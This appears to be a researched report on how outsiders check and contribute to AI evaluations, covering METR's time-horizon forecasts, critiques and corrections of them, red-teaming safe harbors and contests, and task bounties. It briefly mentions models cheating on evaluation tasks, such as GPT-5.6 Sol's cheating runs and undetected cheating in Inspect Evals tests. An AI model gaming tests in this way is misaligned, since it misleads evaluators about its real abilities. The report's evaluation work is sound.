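Forecasters need a series of comparable measurements, and METR's time horizon is one of the few available. Kwa and colleagues used it to predict when a model would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. The trend since 2019 gave a central estimate of mid-2029, and the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave around 2027. Kwa and colleagues warn that most of their uncertainty comes from things the calculation leaves out, such as changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work.

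Newer data brings the date forward. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 doublings. That would happen around January 2027 at one doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, or in early 2028 at the long-run rate of one every 196 days. The starting point is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which gives dates from June 2026 to April 2027 at the faster rate.

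The forecast has arguably already come true, since GPT-5.6 Sol passes 167 hours if its cheating runs count as successes. Under METR's standard rule, the forecast is still open. Anyone who bets on such a forecast should agree on the scoring rule first.

Other organisations reuse METR's numbers, which can make them look better confirmed than they are. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm them. Epoch also wrongly describes a model's time horizon as the length of the longest task it can complete. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

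In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes on its revised suite, 55% higher than on the original suite. Forecasters who take an old model's horizon from one suite and a new model's from the other will mistake some of the difference between the tests for progress.

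## How outside researchers check and extend published evaluations

METR publishes the results of its test runs, so outsiders can recalculate its figures without access to a developer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used only the charts and figures in METR's original paper to suggest why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. He later questioned the measured speed-up at Anthropic.

### A half-life for AI agents

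Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of succeeding at a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes. On Ord's model, it would succeed at half of all 59-minute tasks, a quarter of 118-minute tasks and an eighth of 177-minute tasks.

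The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is T × ln(p) / ln(0.5):

| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 5 seconds |

METR's own curve put the model's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which is close to Ord's 19 given how noisy the data are.

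Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of steps, where failing any one step means failing the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. If that is right, agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier errors, or the average may have mixed strong workers with weak ones.

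METR's curve has two adjustable parameters for each agent, and Ord's has one. Ord thought his curve fit the data about as well overall, but he had compared the two only informally and asked for a proper statistical test.

### What repeated runs can show

Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to Ord's formula. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a lower value means that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task.

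The shape parameter matters most to people who need high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's original formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives 37 seconds.

Zhao argues that these curves can't reveal how risk changes within a task, because they average over tasks that differ in difficulty. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. It would pass about 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. An agent with the same half-life on every task that also passed 71% of one-hour tasks would pass only about 6% of eight-hour tasks. Anyone who looked only at the averages would therefore think that the first agent's risk of failure fell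 as it worked.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours without a failure. This remains true when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If agents succeed in both one-hour runs more often than in a single two-hour run, their failure rate may be rising during the task.

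Zhao found this pattern in METR's original data for all five frontier models. Zhao paired runs from different batches because runs launched together can fail together from a shared software fault, which would make the results look more consistent than they should. In METR's revised data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

Hamilton's curves seemed to show falling risk, while Zhao's test leans towards rising risk. Zhao doesn't claim to have settled the question. The same pattern could appear because the time a task takes a human is only a loose measure of how hard it is for an AI agent. To find out, someone would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include tests of that kind.

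Ord's formula is still a useful rule of thumb for moderate success rates, but not for 99%. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR's entire revised suite has only 228 tasks.

### METR's correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The fitting procedure penalized the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so METR overestimated the model's time horizon.

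The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Weak models' horizons had been underestimated, so they tended to rise.

There is no good evidence that an outsider found the mistake. METR's explanation and Cotra's essay leave out who noticed it, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists only "a modelling error correction". Outsiders were examining the same curves around that time, so one of them may have prompted METR to look again, but METR's own statisticians could equally well have found the mistake.

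Outsiders more clearly influenced what METR did next. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, including Hamilton's Weibull curve. When he left out each family of related tasks in turn and predicted its results, Hamilton's curve did about as well as METR's. The best predictions came from a version of METR's curve that gave every model the same slope.

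Barry also showed that the standard curve can give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. He changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% sooner. Across the alternatives he tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Most of these results stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this doesn't show the estimates are precise.

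Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, published code that refits METR's data with a single command, so others can easily repeat this kind of work.

### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin thinks the real problem is the design of METR's test, which a better curve can't fix. When METR divided its longer tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, no model passed more than 30% of the messier ones. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result, because METR considers messier tasks closer to real work.

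The 30% is out of date because it comes from the models of early 2025, but METR accepts the point behind it. In METR's later work, agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when a computer scored it. The note on the method's limits, by one of the original paper's main authors, reports that METR measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than on software tasks. It adds that, because developers train models on automatically scored work, a test like METR's will overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own.

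Witkin's second objection concerns the people who set the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and it had about three successful attempts per task. Witkin considers this group far too small and too narrow to represent software engineers in general. He also objects that paying them by the hour, at $50 to $100, gave them a reason to work slowly.

The pay scheme is less lopsided than that, because METR also paid the fastest person a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. At $80 an hour, the bonus for a task that takes four hours on average is $320. Working an extra hour earns $80 but could mean losing that bonus. People who expect to be fastest therefore have a reason to hurry, while those with no chance of winning the bonus earn more by taking longer.

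METR accepts that a different group would have produced different times. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%. METR's main defence is that these errors hardly affect the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time wouldn't change.

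Errors in task times that grow with task length would change the doubling time, though not by much over the whole period. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are exact and the longest are three times too long, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range is 11.7 doublings and the doubling time is about 14% longer than METR's estimate.

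This defence is weaker for recent years, when all the progress has been on long tasks, because METR has estimated rather than measured the human times for most of those. Where Barry had both figures, about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time has been overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry stresses that this is very uncertain. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that such errors could also have distorted METR's estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

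Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers during training. He identified 35 of the task families that METR had taken from its HCAST collection. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

Barry tested this by recalculating the horizons using only private tasks, which make up about 85% of the revised suite. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because it had done extremely well on a few public machine learning problems. Leakage is probably not the explanation, because Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the model is also good at similar problems elsewhere. Even so, a handful of tasks had a large effect on METR's best-known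 number.

Witkin is right, and METR largely agrees, that a time horizon is a poor guide to whether a model could do someone's job. But his claim that the graph shows almost nothing of substance is too strong. His objections mostly concern the level of the horizons, and their growth over several years is too large for errors in the human times to explain.

### Reviewing the Mythos 5.1 decision

Outsiders can also check a developer's safety decision, even when they have no data to recalculate. In September 2026 a group of reviewers on the LessWrong forum examined Anthropic's public documents on Claude Mythos 5.1. They assessed whether Anthropic had good grounds for deciding that the model was below CB-2, its threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do without extremely specialised experts.

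The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but they were less satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic's decision depended mostly on experts, possibly fewer than ten, who worked with the model and judged its advice. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With three people, one who is unusually easy or hard to impress can change the overall result.

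The reviewers also noticed a possible elicitation problem in one automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. People were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at about $50, using the rate for another Anthropic model, and put a specialist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model.

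That comparison is rough, since a dollar spent on tokens isn't obviously equivalent to a dollar spent on an expert's time. It matters more whether the model's score would still rise with a larger token budget. It might, since larger budgets improved results on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, where even the smaller budget was ten times this one. But hacking is a very different task. The reviewers asked Anthropic to increase the budget, publish scores at several budgets, or explain why one million tokens was enough.

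The reviewers couldn't find out whether the low budget had affected the result, read the experts' full comments, or check how Anthropic had weighed those comments. They could see that Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy, but had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic might have commissioned one without saying so. They thought an outside evaluator should at least see the private evidence and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for part of an Anthropic risk report.

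The review required subject knowledge and a close reading of the documents, but no special access. Its most useful finding is that the decision relied on so few experts. Any reader of the documents could have noticed this, but not from a bare statement that the model is below the threshold.

### Testing a public model without an agreement

An individual can afford to repeat a question-based test many times but will struggle to pay for long agent tasks. At $50 per million tokens, a set of 322 questions, the size of SecureBio's virology test, would cost about $80 if the model used 5,000 tokens on each. Ten runs of a long hacking exercise would cost $5,000 at 10 million tokens per run, or $50,000 at 100 million. These are upper estimates, because developers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes.

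Researchers who test safeguards have to ask a model for help with something dangerous to find out whether it will comply, and the developer's automated systems may not be able to tell them from real attackers. The developer can suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of service, which may end a study halfway through. Researchers may also worry about being sued for breach of contract or under laws against computer intrusion. An evaluator with a contract can negotiate protection from these risks, but an outside researcher has only the standard terms.

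*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people doing safety research in good faith. The legal promise is not to sue them if they follow rules such as reporting their findings responsibly. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for the research. To prevent attackers from posing as researchers, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people, or offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspends.

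Researchers need both promises because they can't finish a study without an account and may not dare to publish it if they could be sued. The proposal also leaves open the difficult question of who counts as acting in good faith. If the developer alone decides, it could withdraw protection from a researcher whose results embarrass it.

A researcher who finds a serious flaw also has to know whom to tell. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so telling one developer may leave the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three suggestions, all borrowed from computer security. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone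 the flaw affects.

A standard flaw report would help even on its own. If it gives the exact model version, the prompts and the number of attempts, the developer can reproduce the flaw and other researchers can check whether a later version still has it.

Developers have so far been more willing to fund research than to give up their power to stop it. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes that gave approved researchers free credits. Credits cover the cost of using the models, but they don't by themselves permit tests that the terms of service forbid. The developer also decides who gets them, which Longpre and colleagues had criticised in 2024. The embedded assessments that began in autumn 2026 gave much deeper access, but only to organisations the developers had chosen.

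Terms of use change often, so anyone planning to test safeguards should read the current terms first and ask for written permission if they forbid the test. Researchers can also run a model with public weights on rented or borrowed computers. The developer then has no account to suspend, though the model's licence and the law still apply. The results may not carry over to the most capable closed models.

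### Which criticisms got an answer

METR's staff have answered several critics who had no special access. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. It also suggested that METR's choice of curve more or less guaranteed an exponential trend.

A METR employee responded in the comments by fitting a deliberately crude alternative curve, and the trend was still exponential. A reader who reran the analysis without the shortest tasks found almost the same relationship between task length and success. Those replies answered much of the second criticism. But one of the METR paper's authors agreed that the small number of tasks was a serious limitation. He later said he had written about ways people misread the time horizon.

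*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also questioned the small number of tasks. An author of the METR paper replied that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

An outsider's Bayesian reanalysis allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Its 80% horizons depended heavily on whether they were calculated for a typical task or a random one. Barry replied that he had recently built a similar model for METR. He agreed that the random task was the right choice and discussed why their results differed.

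These critics each identified a particular number or step in METR's method, and METR's staff could check the point with data they already had. Most also published on forums that METR's researchers read. Hamilton's curve was especially easy to take up because Barry could run it alongside his own. Witkin doesn't seem to have received a direct reply, perhaps because his main conclusion is about how people should interpret the graph, which METR can't test by rerunning an analysis. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers' requests were harder to meet, because Anthropic could answer them properly only by paying for more runs or showing private evidence to an outsider.

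## How outsiders contribute tasks, baselines, code and test results

METR's critics mostly worked with results it had already published, but outsiders can also help make the tests. They can write tasks, make timed attempts at them, fix evaluation software or attack models in contests, and some of this work is paid. Several of the best-known opportunities have closed or changed since 2024, so the table gives the latest dated information on each.

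| Route | What an outsider submits | Pay or credit | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task bounty | A working task that someone has tried out | At least $300 for each hour the task takes a professional | Closed to new submissions since 18 November 2024, and still closed in July 2026 |
| Other work for METR | A task idea or an offer of services | By agreement | General form open in March 2026 |
| METR baselining | Timed attempts at tasks | $100 an hour plus bonuses | Advertised in early 2025 |
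| New tests for Inspect Evals | A file pointing to the contributor's own code | A public listing | Open in June 2026 |
| Fixes to Inspect Evals | A change to existing code | A public record of the change | Open in May 2026 |
| AISI's bounty | A new evaluation or agent scaffold | A cash award | Launched in November 2024 |

### Which tests outsiders can build

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider how to divide this work between governments, developers and everyone else. They first ask who is able to build a given test, which depends on the expertise, money, classified information and access to the model that it requires. Among those who are able, they prefer whoever can build it quickly and has little to gain from a particular result. They apply this to three examples:

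| Test | What building it takes | Who should build it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Rare expertise, deep access to the model and possibly classified information | Government institutes |
| Whether a model helps people with weapons-related work, using only unclassified information | Rare expertise, but no special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers too |
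| Whether attackers can misuse a model for hacking, tested only through its inputs and outputs | Security expertise, but no special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers too |

Much of the testing for biological risk measures whether a model can explain laboratory methods or work out why an experiment failed. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that this needs no classified material, so outsiders can often contribute without a security clearance. But their criteria don't really address the danger that unclassified information can still pose. An ordered set of questions about making a pathogen, assembled from scattered public facts, is something an attacker might want. Anyone planning such a test would be wise to talk to a specialist evaluator such as SecureBio first.

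Outsiders need less access to build a test than to run it. A person can write a hacking task without having used the model that will attempt it, and an evaluator can later run the task on an unreleased model. But finding the prompts and tools that bring out a particular model's best performance takes repeated attempts on that model.

Thurnherr and colleagues seem too optimistic about the cost of studying how much a model helps people. They assume such a study would be fairly cheap to develop because it involves no long technical process. Designing one might be cheap, but running it means recruiting and paying participants, which most individuals can't afford.

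Their last criterion for a method is how easily a public body can verify that a test works. This matters most for unknown contributors, because an evaluator that can check the work has less need to trust the person who did it. METR's bounty applied this criterion in great detail.

### From an idea to a METR task

METR's *Introduction* to the bounty invited outsiders to submit tasks in areas relevant to risk, such as finding security flaws in a network. Contributors began with a written specification. METR suggested that it cover the agent's resources, the steps of a solution, where an agent might get stuck, the scoring, and whether a person would need to supervise the agent or play a part in the task.

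METR replied to specifications within a few days and recommended asking for this feedback at least once per task. A design flaw takes little work to fix before any code exists. The task's author then built it in METR's format and could add easier or harder variants. METR required a new trial for a variant that changed the goal or the starting point, but not for one that only dropped some of the requirements.

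The main check on a task was a trial run. METR's *Quality Assurance* required someone other than the task's author to attempt it with the same instructions and resources as an AI agent. The tester needed a fair amount of skill in the field (at least a few years' experience for a programming task) and could know nothing about the solution beyond what those materials provided.

Testers timed themselves, noted their progress about every half hour, and saved their code as they went. METR could also use the saved code to start an agent partway through the task and see how it did from there.

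METR accepted less than a full trial in two cases. An author who had already completed the task, for example as homework, knew that the instructions made sense and how long the work took. That author still had to try several answers, ideally including a wrong one, a partly correct one and a good one, and check that each got the right score. For a task too long to try in full, the tester could read the instructions, explore the tools, outline an approach and then continue with hints.

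Testers could use AI to work faster, as long as the AI company wouldn't train on the task, but this made the trial's timing less reliable. METR based authors' payment partly on how long the trial took, so an author whose tester used AI might have earned less unless METR adjusted for it.

METR's *Documentation* required a summary of the task, a longer explanation, the tester's log and the tester's review for the full bounty. METR considered quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing submissions, so it wanted evidence that the task's author had looked for problems.

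### What an eight-hour task paid

METR paid at least $300 for each hour it thought a professional would need to complete a task. An eight-hour task earned $2,400, or up to $3,600 with the 50% bonus for tasks that were especially original, relevant to a threat and easy to run. Time spent waiting for a computer didn't count, so if two of the eight hours went on training a model, the basic payment fell to $1,800. METR could also pay less for repeated steps and for steps that nobody had tested.

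The author and the tester could divide the money however they liked. If the tester took the full eight hours and charged $100 an hour, the author would keep $1,600 of the basic payment. That is $100 an hour if the task took 16 hours to design, build and document, but only $40 an hour if it took 40. The bounty therefore suited people who already had a good unpublished problem from their work or studies. Building one from scratch was risky because METR might not want it.

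A few people couldn't collect the money, for example because their bank was in a country under American sanctions or their US visa didn't permit paid work. METR also offered to acknowledge contributors in the notes to its task suite, and it said it might fast-track people through its hiring process if their submissions were good.

METR had paid more than $100,000 for tasks by the time it stopped buying them. At the basic rate, that would buy about 330 hours of tasks, or roughly 40 eight-hour tasks. That is a lot compared with the 104 tasks longer than a minute in METR's original suite, though some of the tasks it bought may never have gone into it.

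The technical set-up put some people off. In 2023, one prospective contributor knew Python but had never used Docker, the software that creates the task's isolated environment, or TypeScript, the language of METR's sample agent. He couldn't tell which parts he had to write and got an error when he opened one of the agent's files. METR's staff explained what a submission had to contain and that the agent was only for testing tasks. He then asked for a video call, but the staff probably didn't have time to take him through the Docker set-up and suggested he find someone else to help.

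That is understandable for a small organisation, but it meant that a chemist or network administrator with an excellent idea could fail at a step unrelated to the idea. The obvious solution was for the expert to work with a programmer and share the bounty.

In November 2024, METR indefinitely stopped accepting new specifications and finished tasks for the bounty. Its announcement, *Pausing the Bounty*, gives no reason. This is a guess, but checking submissions may have taken more staff time than they were worth, given METR's concern about quality.

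On its *Ideas* page, METR still invited people to email ideas for tasks and to ask about contract work building them. METR's *General Expression of Interest* (2026) also welcomed proposals from contractors offering a specific service. Because there is no bounty to claim, sending METR a short description of a task makes more sense than spending weeks building one in the hope of being paid.

### Attempting tasks for pay

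In early 2025, METR advertised part-time remote work in *Contractor Software Engineers*, offering $100 an hour to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR wanted at least 16 hours from each person by the end of January. Applicants needed no credentials. METR paid them to do a sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours, and judged them on how well they did. They could look at METR's public tasks beforehand.

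There were two bonuses, both tied to the average time that people took on a task. Everyone who succeeded got $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest successful person got another $100 for each hour. If the average was eight hours, four people might have earned:

| Result | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Total | Total per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest success, in 6 hours | $600 | $1,200 | $1,800 | $300 |
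| Success in 8 hours | $800 | $400 | $1,200 | $150 |
| Success in 10 hours | $1,000 | $400 | $1,400 | $140 |
| Failure after 8 hours | $800 | None | $800 | $100 |

The scheme partly addresses Witkin's complaint that hourly pay rewards slow work. Someone who takes ten hours on a task still earns $200 more than someone who takes eight. But if METR has more tasks to hand out, the faster person can spend those two hours on another one, earning the same hourly rate and getting closer to another bonus. The bonus for success also gives people a reason to keep trying, which matters because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts alone.

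Witkin also complained that METR drew on its staff's professional contacts, and the sample task could widen the pool beyond them. One copy of the advertisement appeared on the website of a New Zealand effective altruism group, so some of the new recruits probably came from the movement that Bak-Coleman thinks is too close to evaluators. That seems less worrying here than in a review of a company's risks, because a person's views about AI won't much affect how long they take to fix a program.

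People completing baseline tasks for METR could use the internet but not language models. The rule makes sense because METR needs to know how long a task takes a person without AI, but it may be getting harder to follow. Programmers who now do most of their work with AI may be slower without it than they were a few years ago, which would make a model's time horizon look longer.

METR most lacks human completion times for its longest tasks, and had only estimates for 26 of them in its revised suite. Suppose each of these 26 takes 16 hours and METR wants three successes on each. If half of all attempts fail and everyone works the full 16 hours, each task needs six attempts, which would cost $9,600 in hourly pay and $4,000 in bonuses at the advertised rates. All 26 tasks would cost about $350,000, or 0.5% of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026. The main obstacle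 is therefore probably finding enough people who have the right skills and can spare two full days for a single task, rather than money.

Other companies pay for similar work. In June 2026 Mercor, which recruits skilled workers for AI companies, advertised under the title *ML Research Engineer* for people to attempt open-ended machine learning research tasks with a fixed limit on time and computing. The company offered $75 to $90 an hour and asked for at least 20 hours a week. The advertisement didn't name the client, so people who want their work to support independent evaluation should ask who will use the results.

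METR still needs to measure how long people take on its tasks. *Task Development Engineer*, its job advertisement from August 2026, lists baselining among the duties, along with writing hard new tasks and checking existing ones. But it calls for several years of software engineering and experience building difficult evaluations, so it is aimed at a much more specialised group than the 2025 advertisement was.

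### Adding a test to Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests that run on AISI's software, used to accept contributors' code directly. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the project organised volunteers into groups that ran for five weeks, each with a project manager and five to ten engineers. The engineers spent a week learning the software, and then each wrote a plan for turning a published benchmark into an Inspect test. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan and later a draft of the code, before the engineer submitted the final version.

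Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. The collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and *About the Register* explains that keeping them all in one package had become unsustainable. Different tests could need incompatible versions of the same software, and the checks needed to give users the reliable tests they wanted made submitting one slow and difficult.

Contributors now keep the code in their own public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and Inspect Evals lists it in a register. As of June 2026, Inspect Evals set out the process roughly as follows:

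1. The contributor writes the test with Inspect and makes sure that others can install it.
2. The contributor fills in a short file that describes the test and gives the location and exact version of the code. The file can also include results from running the test on models.
3. The contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change a shared project, to add the file to the register.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the file is complete, the code is public, that version exists, and no other test has the same name.
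5. Anthropic's Claude then reads the code. It checks that the test appears able to run, fits its description and does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords.
6. A human reviewer contacts the people listed as maintaining the test and then adds it to the register.

Contributors can appeal if they think a check has wrongly blocked them, and the register's maintainers can overrule Claude. The exact version number prevents the author from changing a listed test unnoticed. If the author improves the test, someone has to submit the new version. Results can also list the version number of the test that produced them, so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same test.

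A listing is much weaker evidence of quality than acceptance was under the old system. Claude checks that a test has questions and a scorer, but not that the scorer is right, so a test that marks half of all correct answers wrong could pass every check. Contributors who want others to trust their test should show how they validated it, ideally by reproducing a published score and explaining any difference.

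Outsiders can also get someone else's benchmark accepted more easily than their own. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to established tests that are still hard for the best models, especially those that require a model to act and not just answer questions. It generally rules out an individual's own test if nobody has published or adopted it. The register treats much of the project's general guidance as optional, so it's not clear how strictly this still applies. Contributors with a test of their own can open a discussion with the maintainers first.

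### Repairing tests that evaluators already use

Fixing an existing test may help evaluators more than adding a new one. In September 2025, six people at AISI and two at CAISI described their problems with the Inspect Evals collection to Arcadia Impact, which was running it under a contract with AISI. Arcadia Impact's funding request, *Inspect Evals*, reports that some tests crashed. Others failed silently, for example because the tools didn't work properly or a model had cheated without anyone noticing. Users had to check the tests themselves, often repeating others' work.

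Silent failures are a more serious problem than crashes because users may not notice them. They can also spread when evaluators reuse each other's tests. Michael Schmatz of AISI said that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. An outsider who corrects a scoring error in a test like that may make a government evaluator's results more accurate without having any contact with its staff.

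Fixing a fault in Inspect Evals works much as it does in other open-source projects. The contributor reports the fault, makes the change, adds automatic tests for it and runs the evaluation on about ten samples. If the change could affect scores, the evaluation also gets a new version number. Contributors may submit code written by AI, but a person has to review and test it first. They also have to write their own replies to human reviewers, who don't want to talk to a chatbot without being told it is one.

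Inspect Evals' May 2026 guide told contributors to expect a review within a couple of days. Review speed has depended on funding, though. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to usually meet its target of replying within three days, but expected to have fewer than 45. It asked for $50,000 to cover the gap and raised the full amount. One contributor said that the maintainers had reviewed five of his six changes within three working days and accepted all six. Arcadia Impact collected that comment to support its funding request, so his experience may have been better than average.

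*1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes how one engineer got a grant to improve Inspect and ended up working on it for seven months. Very few people can spend that long on it. The maintainers accepted 56 of his changes, 28 of them to Inspect itself and 25 to Inspect Evals. He added support for new kinds of agent and a way to correct scores. Meridian Labs, another group that builds tools for Inspect, based one of its packages on his work. Each change was public, so anyone deciding whether to work with him could read the code and the reviewers' comments.

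### Bounties and red-teaming contests

The UK's AISI launched its own bounty on 5 November 2024, less than two weeks before METR's closed. AISI wanted new agent scaffolding as well as new evaluations, so its bounty, unlike METR's, was open to people who are better at getting results out of models than at inventing tasks.

Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* advertised an event in London to help people get involved in evaluations. Participants would design tasks for testing models before release, and staff from AISI and Apollo Research would run workshops. The prizes totalled £3,400 and 49 people signed up, so the average was about £70 each. The chance to discuss an idea with people who run such tests was probably worth more to most of them than the money.

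UK AISI also published the *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which sets requirements for tests of how well models act on their own. It requires authors to build their test with Inspect and organise the code according to a template. The standard is a useful guide to what an evaluator expects, even for someone who isn't entering a bounty. Before building anything for AISI, it is worth asking whether the institute still takes submissions, since both the bounty and the standard predate its change of name in February 2025.

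In Gray Swan's contests, outsiders contribute attacks rather than tests by trying to make a model break its rules. Successful attacks can then be used to test later models, as they were for GPT-6 Astra.

A contest should also protect people from the account suspensions that other outside testers risk, because the organiser has invited the attacks. That permission probably covers only attacks that target the contest's models and follow its rules. Someone who repeats a winning attack from an ordinary account may still break the developer's terms. The contest may also limit what entrants can publish about their attacks.

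Contests are better for finding weaknesses than for measuring how common they are. A large prize attracts more people and makes them try for longer, so participants may beat the same model more often in a well-funded contest than in a small one.

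## How newcomers gain credibility through fellowships, grants and hiring

Fixes to Inspect Evals and critiques of METR's chart are public, so anyone can judge the people behind them by their work. Evaluators hire in a similar way. METR wrote in a March 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, that it assesses candidates "primarily through work tests", which are short exercises that resemble the job.

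### What evaluators look for

In March METR wanted researchers who notice subtle flaws in methods, can turn a vague question into useful results, and write good papers. By June METR (2026) had merged its research vacancies into one and mainly wanted people to run its evaluations, which takes more software engineering than research insight. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, from August, lists strong engineering, speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts, with good writing now only a bonus. Someone who had prepared for the March job would have been less ready for the August one, so it helps to read the latest advertisement before choosing what to work on.

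METR described good research most specifically in an advertisement from about late 2023. Applicants needed to have played a major role in at least one machine learning project. METR also wanted write-ups that dealt carefully with confounders (other things that could explain a result) and overfitting (tuning a method so closely to one set of data that it fails on others). For example, if an applicant claims that one model is better at hacking than another, a reader will want to know whether both had the same token budget and whether the solutions were already public.

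As of October 2026, Apollo Research's *We're hiring* states that a record of finished code and systems "speaks louder than credentials", and it counts evaluations and red-teaming done outside academia. The company's research jobs also call for direct experience with scheming, deception or methods of controlling untrustworthy models. But its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) accepted independent research as experience and welcomed self-taught candidates. It also asked for a track record of excellent scientific writing.

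Transluce puts reliable results first. In a June 2026 advertisement for a *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, it asked applicants for meticulous work, good experimental design and openness about what they don't know, along with strong programming and deep knowledge of one area of machine learning.

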